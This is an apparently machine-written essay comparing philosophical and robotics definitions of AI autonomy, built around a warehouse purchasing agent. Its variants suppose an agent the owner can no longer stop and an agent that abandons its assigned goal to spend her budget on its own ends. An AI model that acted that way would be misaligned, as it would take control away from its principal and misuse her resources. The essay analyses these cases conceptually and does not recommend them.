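# Is an AGI that chooses its own next action autonomous? Philosophical and robotics definitions compared

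## The question and the terms it uses

Philosophy and robotics both use the term "autonomy", from the Greek words for "self" and "law", but they define it differently. Philosophers use it to mean self-government, in which a being sets the rules or purposes it acts on. Engineers who call a robot autonomous usually mean that it does its work without a person stepping in. The difference matters little for most machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners, because nobody thinks they govern themselves. It matters more for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can handle roughly the range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Such a system could work for months on a single instruction and take thousands of actions that no human commanded. Whether that makes it autonomous depends on which field's definition one applies, and on whether either definition should take precedence.

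### One word in two fields

The robotics usage is easier to define. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, says it covers systems that function properly without direct human intervention, collecting information through sensors and acting on it with no human input in between. Some philosophers, including Julian Nida-Rümelin, object that this blurs the distinction between autonomy and automatism. An automaton moves by itself but follows a program that someone else wrote, whereas an autonomous being makes the rules it follows. Spiegel thinks the boundary is more fluid, because a learning algorithm runs far more independently of its programmers than a coffee machine does.

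The dispute over the word "autonomous" rests on a disagreement about whether the robotics and philosophical notions belong on one scale. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2025) places them on a single scale from weak to strong autonomy. In Yamada's account, a weakly autonomous system chooses and carries out actions under goals set from outside, while a strongly autonomous one sets its own goals and values, which he connects with Immanuel Kant's idea of self-legislation. He holds that a designer gets from weak to strong autonomy by adding a component that lets the system rebuild its own standards of evaluation.

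In *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020) distinguish robot autonomy from human autonomy. They treat "autonomous" as descriptive when applied to a robot, meaning that the machine interacts with its environment without remote control, and as normative when applied to people. In their view, moving from one use to the other confuses what is the case with what ought to be. If they are right, a robot that needs less and less supervision comes no closer to autonomy in the human sense, whereas if Yamada is right, it has at least begun to approach it. Pim Haselager's remark that the two fields talk past each other is consistent with either view.

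It helps to divide autonomy into four narrower kinds. Operational autonomy is the capacity to carry out tasks without human intervention during them, and most robotics definitions describe this. Philosophical accounts generally require more, though they disagree about what. Goal autonomy is the capacity to adopt, revise or drop one's own final goals. Reflective autonomy is the capacity to examine one's own motives and to endorse or change them. Constitutive autonomy, which matters most to theorists who start from biology, is the property of a system that produces and maintains itself as a distinct unit, as organisms do. A system can have one kind without another. A bacterium has constitutive autonomy but not reflective autonomy, since it maintains itself but doesn't examine its motives. A driverless car can cross a town unaided, which is operational autonomy, but it lacks constitutive autonomy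 because it relies on people for maintenance.

### One turn of the cycle

An agent here is a system that repeatedly senses its surroundings and acts on them towards some goal. This thin sense of the word is close to the one in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, where an agent turns a sequence of perceptions into actions. Spiegel notes that philosophers often reserve "agent" for a being with intentions and self-determined goals that it has thought over. The thin sense is safer here because calling a system an agent in the philosophers' sense would assume that it has self-determined goals, which is the point in dispute.

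For example, an agent might buy supplies for a warehouse. In the sensing step, it reads the stock records and finds 400 rolls of packing tape, but the week's shipments will take 900. Its stored records show two suppliers, a cheaper one that delivered late twice in March and a more expensive one that has never been late. It could order from either or ask a third firm for a quote. It weighs these options against its goal, picks the more expensive supplier and sends the order. The order changes the world, since a van will now arrive on Thursday. The next reading of the records reflects that change, and the cycle begins again.

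The control unit is the part of an agent that combines what it has sensed with what it has stored to select its next action. Yamada describes such a part and holds that without it a system's behavior amounts to random output. In current AI systems, it is hard to tell where the control unit begins and ends. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers now deploy a model together with instructions, tools and sometimes calls to other AI systems, and that separating the core model from the rest is becoming impractical. So when someone says that an AI agent chose an action "itself", the word should refer to the whole deployed system.

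A direct command is a human instruction that specifies the agent's next action. "Order 900 rolls of packing tape from the more expensive supplier now" is a direct command. "Keep us stocked with packing tape" is also an instruction, but it leaves the supplier, quantity and day open. An agent can therefore act without direct commands while still acting entirely on instructions. For example, a passenger gives a driverless car a destination, but nobody tells it when to brake. Designers want this because, according to *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), driverless vehicles have to make split-second decisions with no time to consult a human controller.

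The principal is the person or organization an agent acts for, in this case the warehouse owner. Other people also send the agent messages, such as a supplier asking for early payment or a forklift driver reporting a broken pallet, but they are not principals. The agent treats their messages as information about its surroundings, like the stock count.

The agent orders tape to keep the warehouse supplied. If it pursues a supplied warehouse for its own sake, that is its final goal, and having tape is an instrumental goal, one it pursues as a step towards something else. The owner wants a supplied warehouse in order to sell things and make money, so the same goal can be final for an agent and instrumental for its principal. An agent may also form instrumental goals that nobody gave it, such as winning a better freight contract by June, without any change in its final goal. In Yamada's terms,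 this is still weak autonomy, however inventive the agent is.

### AGI with and without autonomy built in

Definitions of AGI have differed over autonomy from early on. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and are "usable" wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. That sounds like a description of a tool. By contrast, in their 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control".

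The best-known definition of AGI that includes autonomy is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter does not explain "highly autonomous". Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026), took the phrase to mean that the system can do the work without a human directing every action, which is only operational autonomy. That is probably the natural reading, since the rest of the sentence is about work. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, checked whether AGI definitions state that a system must set its own goals. The Charter got only a partial score because a machine that replaces a worker presumably needs some autonomy, but the Charter does not state a position.

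The Charter's sentence is the same today as it was in 2018, but OpenAI has been less consistent elsewhere. *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention autonomy. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the company's mission of making AGI benefit humanity but doesn't define AGI. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the same briefing. Because OpenAI applies its definition so loosely, an argument should not rely heavily on the word "autonomous" in it.

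A group at Google DeepMind instead keeps autonomy out of its definition of AGI. In *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with skilled adults, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. They exclude autonomy through two principles, that AGI should be defined by what a system can do, whatever the process behind it, and by its potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it. A separate autonomy scale describes how people and the system divide the work. More capable systems make more autonomous arrangements possible but not compulsory. A developer might build an AGI and "choose not to deploy it autonomously", and the conclusion states that AGI "is not necessarily synonymous with autonomy". A later revision left that point unchanged.

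Much of the recent work on measuring AGI also leaves autonomy out. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and tests for it in ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and vision. It separately defines "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and which could arrive before or after AGI. Burnell and colleagues name ten cognitive faculties, which include planning and other goal-directed abilities but not autonomy. One of their co-authors is Shane Legg, who suggested the title of that 2007 book and co-wrote "Levels of AGI". An exception is *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which makes a minimum autonomy score one of the conditions a system must meet on the way to "Full AGI".

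In *autonomy: the missing AGI ingredient?*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed around 2022 using "autonomy" for a different cluster of abilities, ones to be expected of any AGI: remembering relevant things over years, updating beliefs during operation, and keeping high-level goals stable across settings. An agent would need most of these to run a warehouse for a year. But stable goals are close to the opposite of what a philosopher who cares about goal autonomy wants, and a system could have every ability on the list without being able to revise any of its final goals.

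Under a definition like the Charter's, an AGI is autonomous by stipulation. This tells us very little, because anyone who doubted that a system was autonomous would have to dispute whether it was an AGI instead. The stipulation also covers only the sense of autonomy that the definition uses, which for the Charter seems to be the operational one. The question is only worth asking under a definition like that of Morris and colleagues, where a system can qualify as an AGI while its autonomy is still open. Their own scale doesn't settle the question. Its top level is a "fully autonomous" AI that works without continuous human oversight and consults people when appropriate, but the scale doesn't measure where the AI's goals come from.

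### The warehouse agent

Suppose the warehouse owner hands her purchasing to a system that qualifies as an AGI on capability alone. On 1 January she gives it a single instruction, to keep the warehouse supplied at the lowest cost for a year. The agent then chooses every step itself, without anyone's approval. It may read stock and sales records, ask for quotes, place and cancel orders with registered suppliers, book carriers and write to the staff, but it may not borrow money or sign a lease. This is bounded choice, meaning selection among options whose range depends on design, permissions or surroundings. The owner can still give the agent a different task, narrow its permissions or switch it off. She therefore has retained authority, which is a principal's standing power to redirect, limit or stop an agent, whether or not she uses it.

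Ordinary stock-control software can also run for a year without a direct command, by reordering whenever a count drops below a set level. The general agent has to work out much more. When a port closes, it might read the shipping news, renegotiate a delivery contract, write a small program to forecast demand and persuade the packing staff to use a different size of box, none of which the owner foresaw. Some of these abilities already exist. According to Business Standard, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as able to update records, research a topic online, and install and troubleshoot software, largely on its own once it has a goal. The uninterrupted year is an assumption of the example.

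The example also assumes that the supply goal is the agent's final goal. One could instead describe the agent's final goal as doing what the owner asks, with the supply task as a means to that. Its final goal would then stay the same if she told it to run down the stock and prepare for closure. Treating the supply goal as final is simpler and makes a change of goal easier to recognize.

Three variants each alter one feature of the base case.

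| | Who selects each step | Who approves it | Can the owner redirect or stop the agent? | The agent's final goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | The agent | Nobody | Yes | Supply at lowest cost |
| Variant (a) | The agent | The owner | Yes | Supply at lowest cost |
| Variant (b) | The agent | Nobody | No | Supply at lowest cost |
| Variant (c) | The agent | Nobody | Yes | Something else, after it drops supply |

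In variant (a), the agent drafts each order and waits for the owner to click yes or no. The control unit does the same work as before, and if she always clicks yes at once, the same goods arrive on the same days. Her click is arguably a direct command, because no order goes out without it, though she didn't decide what the order says. For Morris and colleagues, this would be the same AGI in a less autonomous deployment. The Charter's wording has an odder result if it describes how a system actually works, because adding an approval button could then stop the system from being an AGI, and removing the button would make it one again. It is more sensible to read "highly autonomous" as a claim about what the system could do if people let it. Operational autonomy is a capacity in this sense, and the agent in variant (a) has that capacity but isn't allowed to use it.

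Variant (b) removes the owner's retained authority. She may have lost the credentials, or the agent may run on machines she can't reach. If the owner in the base case is content all year and never intervenes, the two agents could place identical orders for identical reasons. Anyone who holds that only the agent in variant (b) is autonomous has to say that autonomy can depend on a power nobody exercised. Some people will find that obvious, as they would for a servant whose master never gives an order, and others will think it changes the subject from the agent to its owner.

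In variant (c), the agent stops pursuing supply as a final goal. Some time in August it begins to spend the purchasing budget on data, because it now pursues a complete record of the world's freight prices for its own sake. If it had only stopped buying tape because the new boxes seal themselves, an instrumental goal would have changed while the final goal stayed the same. Variant (c) comes nearest to what goal autonomy seems to require, but the description leaves out how the change came about. The agent may have reconsidered what was worth pursuing, or a software fault or a tampering rival could have replaced its goal. The purchasing records for August would look the same in each case.

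## The case that acting without direct command is enough

The simplest argument for calling the warehouse agent autonomous relies on how it works from day to day. It settles on each order itself, nobody tells it which order to place, and in robotics that is roughly what the word means. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent's control unit selects its next action.
2. No human commands that unit directly.
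3. A system whose control unit selects actions without direct external command is autonomous.
4. So the agent is autonomous.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about the agent, and step 3 is a claim about the word "autonomous". The conclusion follows if all three are true, but step 2 needs a small change so that it rules out commands from anything external, as step 3 does, and not just from humans. Otherwise, step 2 would be true even of an agent that took every order from a second AI system. Developers do build systems like that. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, and they note that when several agents work together, the user is commonly another AI. The warehouse agent takes no orders from another AI, so the revised step 2 is still true of it.

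Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps. People who think that a computer never really chooses anything, such as the philosopher John Searle, will reject step 1. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes him as denying that superintelligent computers would literally have any motivation, autonomy or agency. A more practical doubt about step 1 is that an AGI might only answer questions and not act. Critics of step 2 could say that "directly" is too vague, since the owner's instruction on 1 January influenced every order that followed. But most philosophers who deny that the agent is autonomous could accept steps 1 and 2. They reject step 3 because they think autonomy also requires goals of one's own, reflection, or a body that maintains itself.

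A defender can't refute those philosophers by citing engineers' definitions, but the definitions do show that nobody invented step 3 just to make the argument work.

### The definitions behind step 3

*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* reports that research on how people and robots work together has predominantly defined autonomy as the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention from a human operator. Individual definitions vary, and whether the warehouse agent qualifies sometimes depends on which one is used.

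The most official definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The warehouse agent meets this definition because it reads the stock records, acts on them and does the work its owner intended. A robot doesn't have to choose its tasks to be autonomous in this sense, although ISO/IEC 22989, a separate standard for AI, includes goals in its definition. People can also keep the power to intervene, since the same vocabulary defines an operator as the person who starts, monitors and stops the machine. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), the draft of a new edition, keeps the definition word for word. It also describes an "autonomous mode", in which a robot carries out an assigned mission without direct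 human intervention, and gives the example of a service robot waiting for a command.

Two older definitions are worded more strictly. One is in George Bekey's 2005 textbook *Autonomous Robots*, which applies the word to systems that can operate in the real world for extended periods without any form of external control. A year is surely an extended period, but the owner could still switch the agent off. If an unused switch is a form of external control, only the agent in variant (b), which she can no longer reach, is autonomous. Bekey was writing about robots that people own and can unplug, so he presumably meant control that someone exercises.

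Rolf Pfeifer's wording from 1996 raises a similar problem. *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) quotes his principle that autonomous agents must function "without human intervention, supervision, or instruction". Read literally, this excludes the warehouse agent, which has worked under an instruction since 1 January, and almost every other robot built for a purpose. Froese and colleagues evidently read him less literally, since they complain that many artificial agents meet such requirements almost trivially. If Pfeifer meant to exclude only instructions given during the work, the agent meets his requirement.

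Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its surroundings, plan accordingly and act on them in pursuit of a particular task, without outside control. The warehouse agent does all of this when it compares two suppliers and buys from one. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* uses a similar definition and gives the example of a delivery robot, which takes orders at intervals and works between them without human oversight. The warehouse agent works the same way, but with very long intervals between orders.

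None of these definitions requires the robot to set the task. Maure and Bruno (2025) make this explicit in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a review of 70 studies of robots that help people in places such as schools and clinics. They judged autonomy by the robot's actions, regardless of who had set its goals. In one study, people gave a robot high-level tasks such as fetching food or cleaning, and Maure and Bruno still classed it as fully autonomous because it performed every action by itself. "Keep us stocked with packing tape" is a similar high-level task.

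Researchers on software agents had reached similar definitions in the 1990s, although their systems had no bodies. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, call a system autonomous if it can act "without the direct intervention of humans (or other agents)" and has "control over its own actions and internal state". This definition is the closest to step 3, even using the word "direct", and its mention of other agents makes the correction that step 2 needed. The warehouse agent meets the first half. Control over its internal state is harder to judge, because it keeps its own notes on late deliveries but can't rewrite the permissions that the owner set. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, objects that even humans don't control all of their internal state, and nobody seriously concludes that humans lack autonomy. The condition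 makes sense only if partial control is enough.

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda" and in a way that affects what it senses later. They expressly allow the agenda to consist of goals that someone else designed in, so the definition doesn't require goal autonomy, despite the phrase "its own agenda". The warehouse system affects what it senses later when Monday's order shows up in Thursday's stock count.

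Russell and Norvig use a different test in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook. They write that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on "the prior knowledge of its designer rather than on its own percepts". A percept is whatever the agent takes in through its sensors. One of their examples is the female sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves it a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and she will do this dozens of times. The wasp is autonomous by the standard of step 3, since nobody commands her, but she has very little autonomy by Russell and Norvig's standard, because her plan is innate and experience doesn't change it.

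By this test, the warehouse agent becomes more autonomous as the year goes on. In January, almost everything it knows about purchasing was built in. By August it has learned from its own records which suppliers deliver late before holidays and how much tape the packers waste, and more of its choices depend on what it has learned. Its relation to the owner hasn't changed. Russell and Norvig's test measures independence from the people who built a system, whereas step 3 concerns independence from the people who operate it. A robot that had taught itself everything it knew but waited for a command before every movement would do well on their test and fail to meet step 3.

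The table applies each definition to the base case, to variant (a) and to an ordinary thermostat.

| Definition | Base case | Variant (a): the owner approves each order | Ordinary thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeifer (1996) | Yes, if the January instruction doesn't count | No | Yes, if setting the dial doesn't count |
| Franklin and Graesser (1996) | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Jennings and colleagues (1998) | Yes | Probably not | Yes, though it isn't an agent |
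| Bekey (2005) | Yes, if an unused switch isn't control | No | Yes |
| Beer and colleagues (2014) | Yes | To a lesser extent | Barely, since it doesn't plan |
| ISO (2021) | Yes | Yes, if ability is what counts | Yes, though it isn't a robot |
| Russell and Norvig | More and more, as it learns | Same as the base case | No |

### When the owner approves every order

The definitions disagree most about variant (a), where each order waits for the owner's click. ISO defines autonomy as an ability, which the agent keeps while it waits, just as a driver stopped at a red light can still drive. Under Bekey's wording, the agent seems not to qualify, because no order takes effect until the owner acts. Feng and colleagues likewise assign a low level of autonomy to a capable agent that must consult its user before each action.

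Maure and Bruno faced a related problem when they recorded who did a robot's seeing and hearing. They listed the human if the robot relied even partly on one, and the robot if human help was optional. If the same rule applied to acting, the agent in variant (a) would be less than fully autonomous, but the agent in the base case would still be fully autonomous, even though its owner could step in at any time.

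Franklin and Graesser's view is harder to apply. While explaining their definition, they say that no other entity should have to interpret and use an agent's output, which the owner seems to do. But the definition itself omits this condition. The agent meets the definition as written, because a draft order affects what the agent reads next, which is the owner's yes or no. Russell and Norvig's test doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the agent's knowledge comes from the same places in both. If anything, the orders that the owner turns down give the agent more to learn from.

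Step 3 states only what is enough for autonomy. If the click is a direct command, the argument doesn't apply to variant (a), and the agent there may or may not be autonomous on other grounds. A defender who goes further and says that this agent isn't autonomous has to accept the awkward consequence that the owner's clicks make the difference, even when the owner clicks without reading and changes nothing about the orders. That is tolerable if "autonomous" describes a working arrangement between a machine and its users. Feng and colleagues use the word this way, and treat the level of autonomy as something a developer can decide separately from how capable the agent is. The consequence is harder to accept if the word describes what kind of thing the agent is.

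### The thermostat objection

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off without being told when. If a control unit is whatever selects a system's next action from what the system has sensed and stored, the thermostat has one. The four steps then prove that the thermostat is autonomous, just as they do for the warehouse agent. They also prove that fully scripted machines are autonomous, including ordinary reordering software.

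Critics conclude that step 3 is false, or that it is true only of a property too common to matter. Froese and colleagues warn that such an inclusive approach could make the concept of autonomy meaningless. They also quote Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who work on evolving robot controllers, as complaining that an agent is hardly autonomous when the experimenter has largely dictated its behavior.

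Jennings and colleagues list thermostats and nuclear reactor control systems as autonomous, along with xbiff, a small Unix program that displays an icon when email arrives. Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat satisfies their whole definition, as does a bacterium, and remark that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". Their definition does exclude a payroll program, because its output doesn't normally affect what it reads later, and it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again.

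A stricter definition, such as Russell and Norvig's, requires learning. An ordinary thermostat then fails, because its designer fixed the rule and experience doesn't change it. The reordering software fails too, because it would keep buying tape after the self-sealing boxes arrived, much as the wasp keeps checking her burrow. But the requirement is still fairly easy to meet. One of Russell and Norvig's examples of a learner is a vacuum cleaner that learns to predict where dirt will appear, so a thermostat that learned when people are usually at home would also qualify. Anyone who found it absurd to call the ordinary thermostat autonomous will probably find it nearly as absurd to say the same of this one.

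Jennings and colleagues rely on flexibility instead. They call a system flexible if it responds to changes in good time, takes the initiative, and deals with other agents and people where that helps. The warehouse agent does all of this when it renegotiates a contract after a port closes or persuades the packing staff to use a different box. But they require flexibility of an agent, and autonomy is only one part of being an agent. They still call the thermostat autonomous and deny only that it is an agent, so their reply narrows the definition of "agent" but not of "autonomous".

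A defender of step 3 could move the flexibility requirement into the definition of autonomy, but would then have to say how flexible a system must be, which is difficult. Franklin and Graesser define "flexible" as having actions that are "not scripted", but a script with ten thousand rules may cope with more situations than a simple learner does. And although no programmer writes out the rules inside a neural network, training can fix its responses as firmly as a script would.

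Sanchis points out that both software definitions include the thermostat, and he proposed a more radical fix. On his account, an agent is autonomous with regard to one of its features, such as its ability to move between computers, if it can choose non-deterministically among several policies for using that feature and can change policy while it runs. "Non-deterministically" means that the same inputs can lead to different outputs. He says an agent with only deterministic choice would be a simple program.

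He built an agent to this design, which moved around a network of Linux machines and collected the names of the users logged in. One part used fixed rules to choose between a random and a circular route. Another part then decided at random whether to keep that choice, switch to the random route or stop moving, which ended the run. The agent passes his test, but so would a thermostat with two heating programs and an electronic coin toss that sometimes overrode the choice between them. The coin toss would make the thermostat work less well, and it is hard to see why it would make it more autonomous. The critics had objected that the designer settled everything in advance, and their objection still applies because the designer also decided to add the coin toss.

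Generality suits the present question better, because an AGI has it by definition. Step 3 would then cover only systems that select their own actions across roughly the range of intellectual tasks that humans can handle. That would exclude thermostats, but only because they lack generality. It would also exclude a driverless taxi that can only drive, which most people consider an autonomous machine. Morris and colleagues therefore had good reason to rate generality and autonomy on separate scales.

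Franklin and Graesser give the remaining reply, which accepts that a system needs very little to be minimally autonomous. Their definition covers the broadest class, and properties such as learning, mobility and flexibility mark out narrower classes inside it. They concede that the broadest class is too large to be useful. This is probably the defender's best reply. It keeps step 3 in the form that engineers use, and it explains why calling the thermostat autonomous sounds wrong. People don't bother to call a thing autonomous when it has so little to do. Russell and Norvig take a similar line about agents. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

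Software that acts without direct command can cause large losses even if it is autonomous in no other sense. MIRI recounts how in 2012 defective code at the trading firm Knight Capital produced millions of automated trading decisions in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. Nobody commanded the individual trades, and the losses did not depend on the software having goals of its own. A definition of autonomy that covers this software is more useful for deciding which machines need watching than one that requires a will.

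Defining autonomy broadly enough to include thermostats does weaken the conclusion, though. The owner of an AGI purchasing agent would then learn almost nothing about it from hearing that it is autonomous. The agent differs from a thermostat in the range of things it can do and the reasoning behind them, and she knew about both when she bought an AGI. The four-step argument could be sound without establishing whether the agent has any more of a will of its own than a thermostat does.

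### Whether a general intelligence would act at all

So far, steps 1 and 2 have held because the example stipulates them. The claim that any general intelligence would satisfy them goes further, and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, denied something close to it in December 2014. Responding to Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had warned that AI could be a danger to humanity, he wrote that the popular dystopian vision of AI is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, a news item from the University of Washington's computer science department, includes extracts from his essay. In them, he compares expecting an AI to start doing what it wants for its own purposes to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations.

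In his lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, Etzioni (2017) called intelligence and autonomy "orthogonal notions", meaning that either can be high while the other is low. His example of high autonomy with low intelligence is teenagers drinking on a Saturday night. His example of the reverse is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It is highly intelligent in a narrow way, but its autonomy is limited to choosing the next move, and it can't decide to play a different game. Computer viruses aren't intelligent at all, but in his view they are dangerous because they copy themselves autonomously from one machine to the next.

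These examples use "autonomous" in two senses. A virus doesn't choose its purpose any more than AlphaGo does. Somebody wrote it to spread, and it is autonomous only in that it spreads without further commands. Etzioni uses the same operational sense when he worries about weapons that make "a life or death decision without a human in the loop". When he discusses AlphaGo and driverless cars, which he says "don't decide where to go", he means the power to choose one's own task. The warehouse agent is plainly autonomous by the standard he applies to the virus, but not by the one he applies to the car, because the owner decided what the agent should work towards. He does grant that AlphaGo is autonomous in choosing its moves, and step 3 requires only that kind of autonomy.

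In *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, SeekingEternity (2014) linked to the essay on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss dangers from AI. A commenter called Kawoomba gave the best-known kind of reply to Etzioni, arguing that a "tool AI", which only solves problems on request, is one program loop away from being an agent. Suppose someone gives a general problem solver the day's stock records and asks for the best next step to keep the warehouse supplied. It returns "order 900 rolls" and stops, like the payroll program. A few lines of code could send that order to the supplier, read the new stock count and query the solver again, for as long as some condition holds. The solver is unchanged, but the system around it now selects actions and carries them out with nobody commanding it. Franklin and Graesser touched on this in 1996, when they wondered what to say about a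 payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month.

Kawoomba compared tools and agents to the knapsack problem and 3SAT, two computing problems that are strictly different, although a solution to one converts easily into a solution to the other. From this Kawoomba predicted that general AI would not arrive as a tool long before it arrived as an agent. Another user, chaosmage, agreed but thought the case needed far more rigor. People's disagreements about what counts as autonomous don't match their disagreements about intelligence, and to that extent Etzioni was right to keep autonomy and intelligence apart.

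The systems developers have built since then fit Kawoomba's picture fairly well. Feng and colleagues describe today's AI agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and act within an environment, and they name products such as OpenAI's Operator and Google's Deep Research. But someone still has to write the loop, connect it to a supplier and let it spend money, so a modest form of Etzioni's distinction still holds. Feng and colleagues also describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which has high autonomy because it works through large volumes of sums in the background without supervision. This agent is close to the calculator that Etzioni offered as an absurdity, though it still doesn't calculate for purposes of its own.

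A user called Unknowns raised a different doubt about the loop. Any working problem solver does some things and not others, so in a loose sense it has "goals" before anyone gives it a task, and these could conflict with the task. If they did, the loop would still produce an agent, but it might not reliably pursue the task.

Luke_A_Somers challenged Etzioni's view that an autonomous machine is one that creates its own goals and has its own will. He answered that an autonomous AI needn't create its own terminal (final) goals, and that the ones people give it could do plenty of harm. It would have to create instrumental goals, but an AI that couldn't do that would be too weak to worry about. MIRI argued similarly in early 2015 that a powerful planner that simply kept outputting the actions its algorithm ranked highest could end up treating people as resources or competitors, without any human-like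 emotions.

The warehouse agent matches Luke_A_Somers's description, since it got its final goal from the owner and worked out on its own that it needed a better freight contract. Etzioni could agree with him about everything the agent does all year, but they would still disagree about step 3, because Etzioni wouldn't call an agent autonomous when somebody else had supplied its purpose. Kawoomba's loop concerns how little it takes to make steps 1 and 2 true, so it doesn't affect that disagreement.

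### A capable system that is not an agent

Some researchers want to build highly capable AI without the loop. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to explain the world from observations, rather than take actions in it to please or imitate people. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty explicitly, so the system doesn't have to commit to one theory when several fit the evidence.

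The warehouse owner might ask a Scientist AI how likely she is to run out of tape by Friday if she uses the cheaper supplier. It would reply with a probability, perhaps 30 percent, and she would place the order herself. A Scientist AI that could do this well enough across the range of human intellectual tasks might count as an AGI under a capability-based definition such as Morris and colleagues', but it wouldn't under OpenAI's Charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems. The four-step argument doesn't show that this AI is autonomous, because no part of the system selects actions in pursuit of a goal.

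One could argue that giving an answer is an action, as displaying "4" is for Russell and Norvig's calculator. Step 1 would then be true of the Scientist AI, but step 2 would be doubtful, because the Scientist AI answers only when someone has just told it to. Franklin and Graesser's definition would probably exclude it too, because it doesn't act so as to affect what it observes next.

Kawoomba's point applies here too. A short program could list fifty possible orders, ask the Scientist AI how likely each one is to keep the warehouse stocked at low cost, place the most promising order and start again. The result would be a purchasing agent much like the one in the base case. Whether a general intelligence satisfies steps 1 and 2 therefore depends heavily on what people connect it to, and a very intelligent system could fail to satisfy them while its owners left it unconnected.

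Bengio and colleagues suggest connecting a Scientist AI to agents as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if that probability was too high. A warehouse agent behind such a guardrail resembles the one in variant (a), except that a probability threshold replaces the owner's click. No human commands the agent, so step 2 holds. Jennings and colleagues also exclude intervention by other agents, but a Scientist AI is designed not to be an agent.

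## The case that an autonomous agent must set its own goals

Before the owner bought her AGI, a purchasing clerk might have done the same job. He compared suppliers, argued with carriers and decided how much tape to order, and for most of the week nobody told him what to do next. Few people would say that this discretion made him autonomous. He had taken the job for his own reasons, perhaps to pay for evening classes, and he could resign when those reasons no longer applied. The AGI also compares suppliers and argues with carriers, possibly better than he did, but nothing in the base case corresponds to taking or leaving the job.

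Many philosophers would therefore reject step 3. They hold that choosing the means to an end somebody else assigned is only skilled execution, however much ingenuity it takes, and that an autonomous agent must have goal autonomy, meaning control over its own final goals. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls the engineers' usual notion of autonomy "oddly weak" because an agent with a fixed purpose doesn't, in Kant's phrase, give itself the law.

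### Engineers who agree

Some engineers also hold this view. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), an international standard on AI concepts and terminology, is stricter about autonomy than ISO's robotics vocabulary. It defines an autonomous system as one "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that merely "functions without human intervention" under specified conditions is automated. So a robot that does its work unaided can be autonomous under the robotics vocabulary but only automated under ISO/IEC 22989.

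Other entries in ISO/IEC 22989 are consistent with this wording. An AI agent is an "automated entity", and an AI system produces its outputs for "human-defined objectives". AGI is one type of AI system, so on a strict reading it works towards objectives that people defined, and it is autonomous only if it can change those objectives or its domain of use. The standard calls a system that operates under external intervention, control or oversight "heteronomous". That term seems to fit the warehouse agent, although, as with Bekey's wording, this depends on whether a power that the owner never uses counts as control.

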